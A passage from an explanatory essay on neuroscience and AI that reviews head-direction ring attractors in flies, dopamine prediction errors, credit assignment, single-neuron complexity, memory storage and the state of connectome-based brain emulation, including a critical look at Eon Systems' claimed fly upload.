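where θ is the direction a cell stands for, Jᵢ is a negative number that gives everyone some inhibition, and Jₑ sets the strength of the part that depends on direction. If Jᵢ is −1 and Jₑ is 3, cells for the same direction excite each other with strength 2, while cells for opposite directions inhibit each other with strength 4. The result is a single bump of activity that keeps itself going and marks the current heading. Such a network is called a ring attractor. To move the bump when the animal turns, the theorists added two further sets of cells, one that pushes it clockwise and one that pushes it anticlockwise.

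Nobody could check the wiring in rats, but in 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman studied fruit flies, in an experiment described in *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*. They held each fly by the head and let it walk on a floating ball, so that its steps turned a pattern on a surrounding screen. The neurons they watched send branches into a ring-shaped structure with sixteen wedges. A bump of activity covered five or six wedges and moved round the ring as the fly turned. The bump had other properties that theorists expected of a ring attractor. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists several, including that the bump locks onto one of two competing landmarks and occasionally switches to the other.

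Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, then studied the cells that move the bump. These neurons receive signals from the compass cells and send their own signals back to the ring one step to the side. The step is clockwise for neurons on the left side of the brain and anticlockwise for those on the right. When the fly turns left, the left-hand cells become more active and move the bump clockwise, which keeps it aligned with the outside world. The difference in activity between the two sides followed the fly's turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65 in ten flies. Blocking the output of these cells showed that the compass activity depends on them. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, later mapped every neuron and connection in the region.

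The head-direction circuit is among the best-explained in neuroscience. Theorists worked out what it had to compute and how it could do so, and anatomists then found the parts, an order of events that Chang, Huang and Lo (2023) confirm in *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*. The principle also doesn't depend on the particular animal. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the fly's circuit and the locust's, which differ in their connections, and found that both could work as ring attractors. The fly's version responded faster to turns and the locust's coped better with noise. An engineer could use the same principle in a robot.

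Theorists had thought that an accurate ring needed a great many neurons, because in a small one the bump should slide towards a few particular directions. The fly has far fewer neurons than they expected, yet Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, saw no such sliding in flies that had stopped walking. They worked out that a ring of N neurons can hold any heading if Jₑ has one of N − 3 exact values, so a ring of six has three settings that work. However, small tuning errors or a little noise do more harm in a small ring than in a large one.

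Even in the fly circuit, the wiring matters a great deal but is not enough without the right physiology. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) simulated the circuit with 400 combinations of six physiological quantities. The real wiring held a bump of activity in 42 percent of them, compared with 10 percent or less for shuffled and rewired versions.

### Dopamine and reward

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release over wide areas. The standard theory is that brief changes in their firing signal a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The usual formula is

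δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here δ is the error, r is the reward just received, and V is the future reward the animal expects in a given situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice, worth 1, always follows. A monkey has partly learned this, so its V for the light is 0.5, and we can set γ at 0.9. When the juice arrives, the monkey expects nothing further, so V(next) is 0 and

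δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

The juice was better than the monkey expected. It raises its prediction by a fraction of the error, say a fifth:

new V(light) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

The next time the light comes on, the monkey was expecting nothing a moment earlier and has had no juice yet, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54. As V for the light approaches 1 over many repetitions, the error at the juice shrinks toward 0 and the error at the light grows toward 0.9. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, δ is −1 when the juice would normally arrive.

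Wolfram Schultz had recorded almost exactly this pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice instead, and they paused when the juice failed to come. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected these recordings to the formula in 1997. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed this kind of learning in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' theories of animal conditioning rather than studies of neurons, and AI researchers were already using it. The principle works in both brains and machines, but engineers did not need neuroscience to discover it.

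The evidence against the theory has grown. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. When rewards come every ten minutes, each one produces ten times as much learning as when they come every minute, so the mice learn the same amount in an hour either way. Standard models treat each pairing of signal and reward as a chance to learn, so they predict that more pairings in an hour should produce more learning. The formula could fit this result if the learning fraction depended on the interval, but nothing in the formula explains why it should.

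In the rival model these experimenters favour, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what might have caused it, and dopamine signals that something is worth learning as a cause. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory of earlier events in this model fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, object that the usual models predict when a reward is due by giving every possible stimulus its own ready-made set of timing signals. This would be unworkable for a brain that may meet any number of stimuli, so they propose that the brain also learns the timing. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports general agreement that prediction errors drive learning but much controversy about how the brain computes them,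 which seems a fair description of the field.

### Why the successes are hard to extend

Whittington and Dorrell note that many of the best cases, including the ring and reward learning, involve simple, well-defined computations. Keeping track of a heading means adding up turns. A theorist can write that down in one line, work out what sort of network would do it, and tell an experimenter what to look for. Nobody can write a comparable line for vision or language. Even the output of understanding a sentence is unclear, since a listener may answer, laugh, change a plan or do nothing.

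Whittington and Dorrell see a way round this: researchers can train an artificial network on a task and compare its solution with the brain's. Networks trained to track their own movement have learned the same kind of attractor as the fly's, without anyone building it in. Networks trained to remember structured sequences have learned to keep the items in separate slots, much as the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to do. But someone still has to choose the task, and Whittington and Dorrell describe their own thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

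### How does the brain know which synapses to change?

When you miss a shot at tennis, a few of your trillions of synapses contributed to the error and should change. Working out which ones is the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed.

A chain of two connections shows why this is awkward for a brain. An input x passes through a weight w₁ to a middle unit and then through w₂ to the output, so that the output is w₁w₂x. To reduce the error, the training program changes w₁ in proportion to

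(desired output − actual output) × w₂ × x

If the output is too low, w₁x must rise when w₂ is positive and fall when w₂ is negative, so the right change to the first connection depends on the strength of the second. A computer can read that strength from memory, but a synapse can respond only to what reaches it, and nerve fibres carry impulses one way. Francis Crick made objections of this sort in 1989, and Whittington and Dorrell still regard exact backpropagation in the brain as implausible.

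Dopamine alone does not solve the problem. A broadcast signal can indicate to many synapses that an outcome was better than expected, but not which synapses contributed to it. Each synapse could vary slightly at random and keep the variations that were followed by better outcomes than expected. This would work eventually, but with millions of synapses varying at once, the effect of any one would be very hard to detect.

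Researchers have made several better proposals. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if its errors travel back through fixed random connections, because the forward weights gradually adapt to them. Other models carry the error in separate branches of a neuron, or learn from local mismatches between prediction and input. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several such methods did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of photographs, but the following year Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to its performance with feedback connections that learn to match the forward ones. A brain could therefore do it in several ways, but no experiment has shown which of them, if any, the cortex uses.

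If the brain learns by something close to backpropagation, engineers already have this principle, but if it uses a method that learns more from less experience, they may be missing one of the most useful things they could learn from the brain.

### What does one neuron compute?

Artificial neural networks go back to a very simple picture of the neuron. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that a neuron is a logic device that is either on or off. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are far more detailed, but they describe a squid's nerve fibre. A large neuron in the cortex receives signals at thousands of synapses spread over branches called dendrites, parts of which can produce small electrical events of their own.

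In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London took a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it random patterns of input, and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors open fully only if the voltage around them has already risen, so neighbouring synapses can strengthen each other's effect.

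A cortical neuron is clearly more complicated than a unit that adds up its inputs, but the result doesn't show that one brain cell is equivalent to a deep network, as people often assume. The networks imitated a simulation, which may be wrong about the living cell, and the number of layers needed depends on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulation with a model that had fewer than ten thousand adjustable values, where the earlier networks had millions. Its built-in, slowly fading memories suited the task better.

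It is unclear how much the brain uses the extra complexity. If pushed, Whittington and Dorrell would bet that dendrites, ion channels and spikes usually play a lesser role in determining which algorithm the brain uses, though they admit exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of spikes. Megha Sehgal, who works on dendrites at the University of California, Los Angeles, is less confident. She says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) that "we barely understand how a single neuron computes information".

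### Where are memories, and in what form?

In 1953, surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterward he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many from his earlier life. The hippocampus therefore seems necessary for forming such memories, while much of long-term memory must be stored elsewhere, probably across the cortex.

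Neuroscientists disagree more about the physical form that memories take. A survey published in 2025 found that most think memories are stored in synapses, meaning both which neurons connect and how strongly. An experiment by Tomás Ryan and colleagues in 2015 suggests that connection and strength may play different roles in memory. They gave mice a shock in a particular box and tagged the hippocampal neurons active at the time, so that light could switch them on later. They then gave some of the mice a drug that stops cells making new proteins. The next day these mice showed little fear of the box, and their tagged neurons lacked the strengthened synapses found in untreated mice. Yet when the researchers switched on the tagged neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. The memory had survived without the strengthening, perhaps in the pattern of connections, though the mice could not recall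 it normally.

A minority of researchers think that memories are not stored in synapses. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that a brain must store numbers, such as durations and distances, in a form it can calculate with, and that molecules inside neurons would do this better than synapses. In 2018 David Glanzman's group took RNA from sea slugs that had become jumpy after repeated shocks and injected it into slugs that had not been shocked, which then became jumpier too. This shows that molecules can pass on a general change in sensitivity, but it is far from showing that they can hold the memory of a face or a telephone number.

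### What do all the cell types do?

Atlases of the brain have grown quickly because laboratories can now read which genes are active in individual cells. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from human brains into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. In the same year Zizhen Yao and colleagues found 5,322 clusters in the mouse brain. The numbers depend on how finely researchers divide the cells, but nobody expects the count to fall to a handful.

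An atlas of this kind is very useful to experimenters because it shows which genes they can use to find a type of cell and switch it on or off, but it doesn't show what the cell does. Researchers know what several cell types do in the fly's compass because they also know what the whole circuit is for. For most cell types in the human brain, they know neither the cell's function nor the circuit's. Some of the variety in the brain's components may have little to do with intelligence. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that different types of inhibitory neuron help to keep activity stable, and that overlapping kinds of ion channel keep neurons working as the temperature changes. An engineer using silicon might be able to leave such features out, but would first have to identify them.

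### Language and reasoning

Brain scans and injuries have shown that language depends, in most people, on a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Some patients who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess, so a good deal of reasoning must be possible without language. Difficult problems of many kinds engage a different set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes.

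Knowing where in the brain something happens is only a first step toward knowing how it happens. No other animal has human language, so researchers can't study it with most of the methods that worked in flies and mice. They depend on patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2024 Mohsen Jamali and colleagues recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex while such patients listened to sentences. Some cells responded to words with related meanings, and their responses depended on the sentence a word appeared in as well as on its sound.

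That is real progress on Novella's complaint that nobody could say how the brain represents a word. But it does not explain how neurons combine words so that "the dog bit the man" means something different from "the man bit the dog". Researchers can likewise name brain areas that reasoning needs and find cells that track a rule or progress towards a goal, but they cannot yet describe the steps by which a network of neurons solves an unfamiliar problem.

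### What neuroscientists expect

In 2025 the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked twelve people whether anyone will ever understand the brain. Most doubted that a complete understanding was possible. Julia Harris could not imagine scientists ever being able to say they had finished, and Botond Roska thought that after explaining the circuits, they would still have to explain every cell, gene and protein. Arjun Bharioke, whose answer is more relevant to engineering, said that neuroscientists given a circuit of neurons would not even have general rules for guessing what it might do.

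Others were more hopeful, largely because they set a lower standard for understanding. Dayan thought a coarse model could be enough for a particular purpose, and hoped that neuroscience would help psychiatrists make predictions and design treatments in the medium term. Pieter Goltstein doubted that anyone would understand every detail but said that people can certainly understand basic principles. Ehud Ahissar expected practical understanding to grow gradually, helped by building things, although he thought full understanding would take forever. He also rejected Marr's approach, arguing that brains evolved to survive and nobody ever gave them tasks. Dileep George, who works on AI at DeepMind, wanted a system that generalises and learns as efficiently as people do, and a detailed map from it to the brain's circuits, but he would not guess how long this would take.

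Twelve invited opinions are not a representative survey, and they addressed a harder question than Kurzweil's. A person can doubt that anyone will ever explain every protein in the brain and still expect researchers to find the main principles of intelligence within ten years.

*Inventing the Future*, a roadmap published in August 2025 by the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative, says that after a decade of work "we are now beginning to understand the core building blocks of the brain". Its ten-year goals include delivering fundamental principles of brain function that can inform AI. A funding agency has reasons to make its goals sound reachable, but it would be unlikely to list these principles as a goal if it thought it already had them.

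The NIH BRAIN Initiative's archives hold nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine separate repositories, and the initiative says researchers cannot discover important relationships between molecules, circuits and behaviour while the data remain disconnected. It plans to spend the first two years of its roadmap on common standards and shared searches. It also says there are few ways to turn biological mechanisms into computational principles that are both true to the biology and practical for engineers, and it wants more work on how brains learn through having bodies. Kurzweil's two decades end in 2030, about five years before the roadmap's principles are due.

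## Does a complete wiring diagram let anyone rebuild a nervous system?

If neuroscientists can't yet state the principles of intelligence, engineers might try copying a brain instead. Allen and Greaves doubted in 2011 that scans would capture enough for this to work. The usual starting point is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers have had one for a small worm since 1986 and for the brain of an adult fruit fly since 2024. They have made more progress with the fly's wiring than with the worm's, although the fly has several hundred times as many neurons.

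The goal is an emulation, which must do more than behave like the animal. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it had no memory of it.

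### How researchers make a connectome

An anatomist preserves the brain with chemicals, removes it and cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper. An electron microscope photographs each slice in enough detail to show single synapses. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron's outline from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, such as breaking one fibre in two or joining fibres from different cells.

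The worm's wiring diagram took about fifteen years to make. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the job, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. In 2018, people tracing the first neurons in a complete set of fly brain images needed about 11 hours per neuron. At that rate, 140,000 neurons would have taken almost 800 working years, but better software cut this to 33 working years of proofreading.

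The finished map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them, but not how strongly one neuron affects another. Modellers often assume that twice as many synapses have twice the effect. The images also give little direct evidence of whether a connection excites or inhibits, which depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases and the receptors on the receiving one. For the fly, software predicts the chemical from how the synapses look. The modeller must then know what that chemical does in a fly, since glutamate mostly excites neurons in the human brain, but the best-known model of the fly's brain treats it as inhibitory.

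Some signals don't use synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift to cells the neurons don't touch, and a map of synapses doesn't show where these chemicals go. Neurons also pass current directly through gap junctions, tiny channels between two cells, which the maps often miss. And because the map is made from a dead animal, it shows the wiring at one moment but not how experience was changing it.

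These omissions matter even in small circuits. About thirty neurons control the rhythms of a crab's stomach, and physiologists have known their wiring for decades. When researchers bathe the cells in different natural chemicals, the same wiring produces different rhythms.

### The worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with about 300 neurons. The 1986 map of its nervous system combined parts of several animals, including a larva and an adult male, and other groups have since mapped about ten more worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, although the pairs of neurons that touch each other are mostly the same.

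A modeller with this map still needs to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes and instead signal by gradual changes in voltage, so a simple threshold rule can't describe how they respond. An electrode gives precise measurements, but only from one or a few cells at a time, in a worm cut open and fixed in place. Cameras can record many neurons at once if the worm carries a gene that makes active cells glow, but a moving worm is hard to track. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that its head swings nearly twice its own width every second while the body twists into shapes that no current tracking program can follow. The best recordings capture about half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one free to crawl.

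In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the signals. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted. Some signals reached neurons with no direct connection to the activated one. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, some of these responses disappeared, so these chemicals had probably carried the signals outside the synapses. Some neuropeptides acted in less than a second, although biologists usually think of them as slow. Randi's measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

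The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

The best-known attempt at a complete model is OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011. Its builders had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and estimated the rest from other animals. Their virtual worm can crawl, but so far signals have passed only from its nervous system to its body, so it does not respond to what it touches. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends signals back to the nervous system. It models 136 neurons and 96 muscles, and moves towards food in realistic zigzags. Its builders used a computer to choose the synapses' properties so that the model's activity matched recordings, and they checked only five of the neurons individually against real cells. The match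 therefore partly results from the fitting, and many other settings might also have matched.

Randi's result supports the conclusion that the wiring alone is not enough to predict where signals will go. Forty years with a complete wiring diagram have not produced a working model of the worm, but this does not show that connectomes are useless, as sceptics sometimes claim, because modellers have never had the other measurements they need. The worm is also in some ways harder to record than larger animals.

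### The case for building the worm from the bottom up

Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, and Konrad Körding of the University of Pennsylvania think the missing measurements are now within reach. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), they compare the brain to a microchip. Engineers know how transistors behave, so they can simulate a chip from its parts before making it. Neuroscientists usually start instead with an effect they have noticed and test one explanation at a time. The brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of kinds of molecule, so nearly every explanation they think of will be wrong.

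Their plan is to activate each neuron in a living worm while recording the others, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animal. They would map these with expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show fine details and labelled proteins. After repeating this with many worms, they would build a model and test it on new cases. For example, they could remove an ion channel from the model and a living worm, and see whether both changed in the same way.

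Boyden and Körding say that the tools for mapping and controlling neurons already work at the scale of the worm's whole nervous system. They admit that the existing data are too small for a whole-worm model and come from different animals, which makes them hard to combine. Their claim about the tools also seems generous, because nobody has recorded more than about half the worm's neurons at once.

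One neuron's effect on another may also depend on what the rest of the worm is doing. The worm's three hundred neurons make about 90,000 ordered pairs, and experimenters might have to measure many of them again in hungry, sleepy and well-fed worms. That work is still finite. An earlier proposal for a similar project assumed thousands of hours of experiments, which is not much for a large science project. If any nervous system can be modelled from its parts, the worm's is a sensible place to start.

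### The fly

The map of the adult fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting value, and when the voltage passes a threshold the neuron fires and resets. When neuron j fires, it pushes the voltage of neuron i up or down in proportion to

sⱼ × nᵢⱼ × W

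Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i on the map, sⱼ is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the size of one synapse's effect. If one neuron makes 30 excitatory synapses on a cell, another makes 10 inhibitory ones, and both fire together, their combined effect on the cell is 30W − 10W = 20W.

W was the only number that Shiu's team fitted, and it had the same value everywhere. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They then simulated other tastes and the touches on the antennae that make a fly groom itself, and predicted which neurons would respond and which the behaviour needed. Of 164 predictions tested in living flies, 91 percent were right. The model also suggested that a poorly understood group of taste neurons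 inhibits feeding. A companion study used the model to find circuits that make a walking fly stop.

The model made many correct predictions with only one fitted number, which is good evidence that a circuit's wiring reveals a lot about what it does. However, Shiu's team chose two circuits that biologists already understood well, each with a fairly direct path from a sense organ to a movement. Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, while a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most of the slower chemical signals, and Schons points out that it cannot fly, socialise, learn or sing.

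Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system that kept the mapped wiring but left the strengths of the connections adjustable, then trained it to detect movement in film clips. Many of its cells then behaved like the corresponding cells in a real fly, including those that respond to movement in one direction. The model depended heavily on accurate data about the wiring and about which synapses excite and which inhibit. It worked so well partly because the researchers knew what this part of the brain is for and could train the model on the right task, which nobody can yet do for most of the fly's brain.

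### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu is senior scientist, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, rubbed its front legs together and drank from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". According to Carboncopies, Eon's chief executive Michael Andregg seemed to confirm a couple of days later that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

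Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched food or had dust on its antennae, the program sent current into the matching sensory neurons of a brain model based on the 2024 work. Activity spread through the connectome, and every 15 milliseconds the program exchanged signals with a simulated body that other researchers had built. The program read only a few output neurons, including two types that control turning, one that sets forward speed, and MN9 for feeding.

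The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon's system seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a male fly, this contains about 33,000 neurons, which help coordinate its six legs. Eon's brain model could signal "turn left", but other software had to determine how the legs should move. A realistic walk is therefore evidence that the body software is good, but it is little help in judging whether the brain model is a faithful copy.

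*The digital sphinx* makes the same point with a deliberately absurd model in which a worm's brain controls a fly's body. After training by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn more reward, this model also produced lifelike behaviour. Eon's case differs because the company said its fly's behaviour came from the connectome, not from such training. Still, the worm-fly model shows how easily a system with the wrong internal workings can produce a convincing video.

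Some of Eon's advisers were unhappy. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, head of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. Andregg stood by his claim but later conceded that the result was not a perfect replica.

Whether the model covers a whole brain depends on the threshold. The 2024 model had about 127,400 neurons, or 91 percent of 140,000. That meets the 90 percent threshold in the full *State of Brain Emulation* report but not the 95 percent threshold in the online version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Shiu co-authored both and, as the online version discloses, owns shares in Eon. Meeting either threshold would not make the model accurate. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the virtual fly and in living ones, and see whether both lost the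 same abilities.

The release of a connectome covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord led to many more demonstrations, with virtual flies apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of them did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had overlearned a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

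### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest detailed map of its brain, published in 2025 by a consortium called MICrONS, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons in the living mouse over nearly twenty hours, so they can compare what a cell did with how it was connected. The map is still being checked, because software traced most of the fibres and by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long output fibres.

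Later in 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated the entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and each neuron consisted of many small compartments with their own electrical properties. Simulating one second of brain activity took about half a minute. The researchers were mainly testing whether a computer could run a model of this size at a reasonable speed, and it could.

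They did not test whether the model worked like a particular mouse's cortex. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse cortex, so they had to estimate the connections from partial data. There are also no recordings of nine million neurons to check the model against. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons at two images per second, which is far too slow to show individual spikes. A simulation like this could become very useful once researchers have better data to put into it, but at present we learn more from it about computing than about how a mouse's cortex works.

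The Allen Institute had tested a smaller model of the mouse's visual cortex in 2020, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The researchers showed the model moving stripes and compared its neurons' firing rates and preferred directions with recordings from real mice. They had used the same kind of recordings to adjust the connections, so good agreement was less impressive than it would have been on entirely new data.

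### Markram's ten-year promise

Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was building a detailed simulation of part of a rat's cortex. In 2009 he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". John Horgan quoted him in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* but did not believe him. Markram's simulation had no senses and controlled no body, and its activity looked like that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. Horgan thought that neuroscientists understood too little to know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out. Markram had recently made a similar complaint, that the neurons in IBM's simulated "cat brain" were far too simple.

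In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two ten-year flagship projects, with an expected budget of about a billion euros. Many neuroscientists thought the plan was too narrow and large-scale simulation was premature. When the project's leaders removed a group working on cognition from its core in 2014, critics published an open letter that asked for an independent review and threatened a boycott. More than 700 people eventually signed it. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and Markram and the two other directors lost control of the project.

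The project ended in September 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It left a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online service called EBRAINS for sharing data and models, new brain-inspired computers, and personalised models meant to help surgeons find the source of a patient's epilepsy. Its scientists published thousands of papers. It did not simulate a whole human brain, which was no longer its main aim after 2015.

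Blue Brain continued separately. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model it published in 2024, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. With no connectome to copy, Blue Brain's researchers positioned computer-generated neurons, connected them where their fibres passed close together, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a possible brain that is only statistically realistic. Very different model settings can also produce similar overall activity, so matching a real brain's activity doesn't prove that the model produces it in the same way.

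In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons says the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of brain time. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. So about five years after Markram's deadline, computers could run a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, but the information needed to make it a human brain was still missing.

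### Why data are the main barrier

A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons, more than six times as many as the worm has. If computing power were the obstacle, someone would have emulated the worm long ago. Schons and his co-authors think that the main barrier is the lack of data for setting the models' parameters. The gap between mapping and recording is large in every animal they studied:

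| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Single neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All, in several animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80 percent |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Parts of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 percent | About 1 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth | Small samples, in patients |

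No animal reaches 95 percent in the last column. Even the recordings that come closest cover only minutes or hours and are usually too slow to show every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, including the number of neurons, the accuracy of the connections, and the ability to learn. No model scored highly on all ten.

Recording neural activity will probably remain harder than mapping the wiring, because experimenters have to observe a living brain all at once, while anatomists can spend years on dead tissue and divide it among many microscopes. Experimenters can at least use a wiring map to decide where to look. The fly's 140,000 neurons make about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about one pair in ten thousand is directly connected. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, there are about two million influences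 to measure instead of 20 billion. The results from Randi's worms suggest that this assumption may sometimes fail.

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals and use the data to learn rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers could then apply these rules to a mouse connectome without recording every cell. They do not know whether rules learned from worms, fish and flies will hold in mammals. Cost may be less of an obstacle than it was. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars, but Schons now thinks new methods could cut the cost of the whole map to about 100 million.

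More data would not settle everything, because nobody knows which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. With a sufficiently detailed model of a worm, researchers could remove the gap junctions or the neuropeptides and see which behaviours failed. This is a reasonable reply to Horgan, but it first requires a model good enough for its failures to be informative. The Allen Institute reports an estimate of three to eight years for complete fly and zebrafish emulations.

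### What a working emulation would leave unexplained

If someone emulated a human brain, and the emulation talked, learned and solved problems as well as the original person, it would meet any ability-based definition of intelligence that the person met. It would also show that people can build intelligence without first knowing its principles. But without those principles, its makers still couldn't design an intelligent system that works differently, just as someone who copies a mechanical clock tooth for tooth can't design a quartz watch without knowing how clocks keep time.

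The builders of a working copy would have learned which features of neurons and synapses it has to include. That knowledge concerns Marr's bottom level, the hardware, and does not show what problem a region of cortex solves or what procedure it uses. In the model that Boyden and Körding propose for the worm, each measured relation between input and output would work like a node in an artificial neural network. The model could predict the worm's next turn without providing a general rule for finding food.

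Engineers would need the missing rule as soon as they wanted to change the design. Aircraft designers who understand lift can design wings that differ from a bird's. Engineers with an emulated brain could copy it or run it faster, but they would not know which of its 86 billion neurons were unnecessary, or what to change to make it learn from fewer examples.

An emulation would still be very useful for experiments. Researchers could record every neuron, silence any of them and replay the same moment as often as they liked. Schons expects that building brains on computers will lead people to understand them, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman's remark implies that creating something is necessary for understanding it, but not that it is sufficient. Theorists had worked out the ring of cells in the fly's compass before anatomists mapped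 it, so they knew what to look for in the wiring. Boyden and Körding hope that patterns found in a digital worm might inspire new designs for AI. Such patterns could be the kind of principles an engineer needs, but someone would still have to find them in the model and work out what they do.

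## Would today's methods recover the principles from the data?

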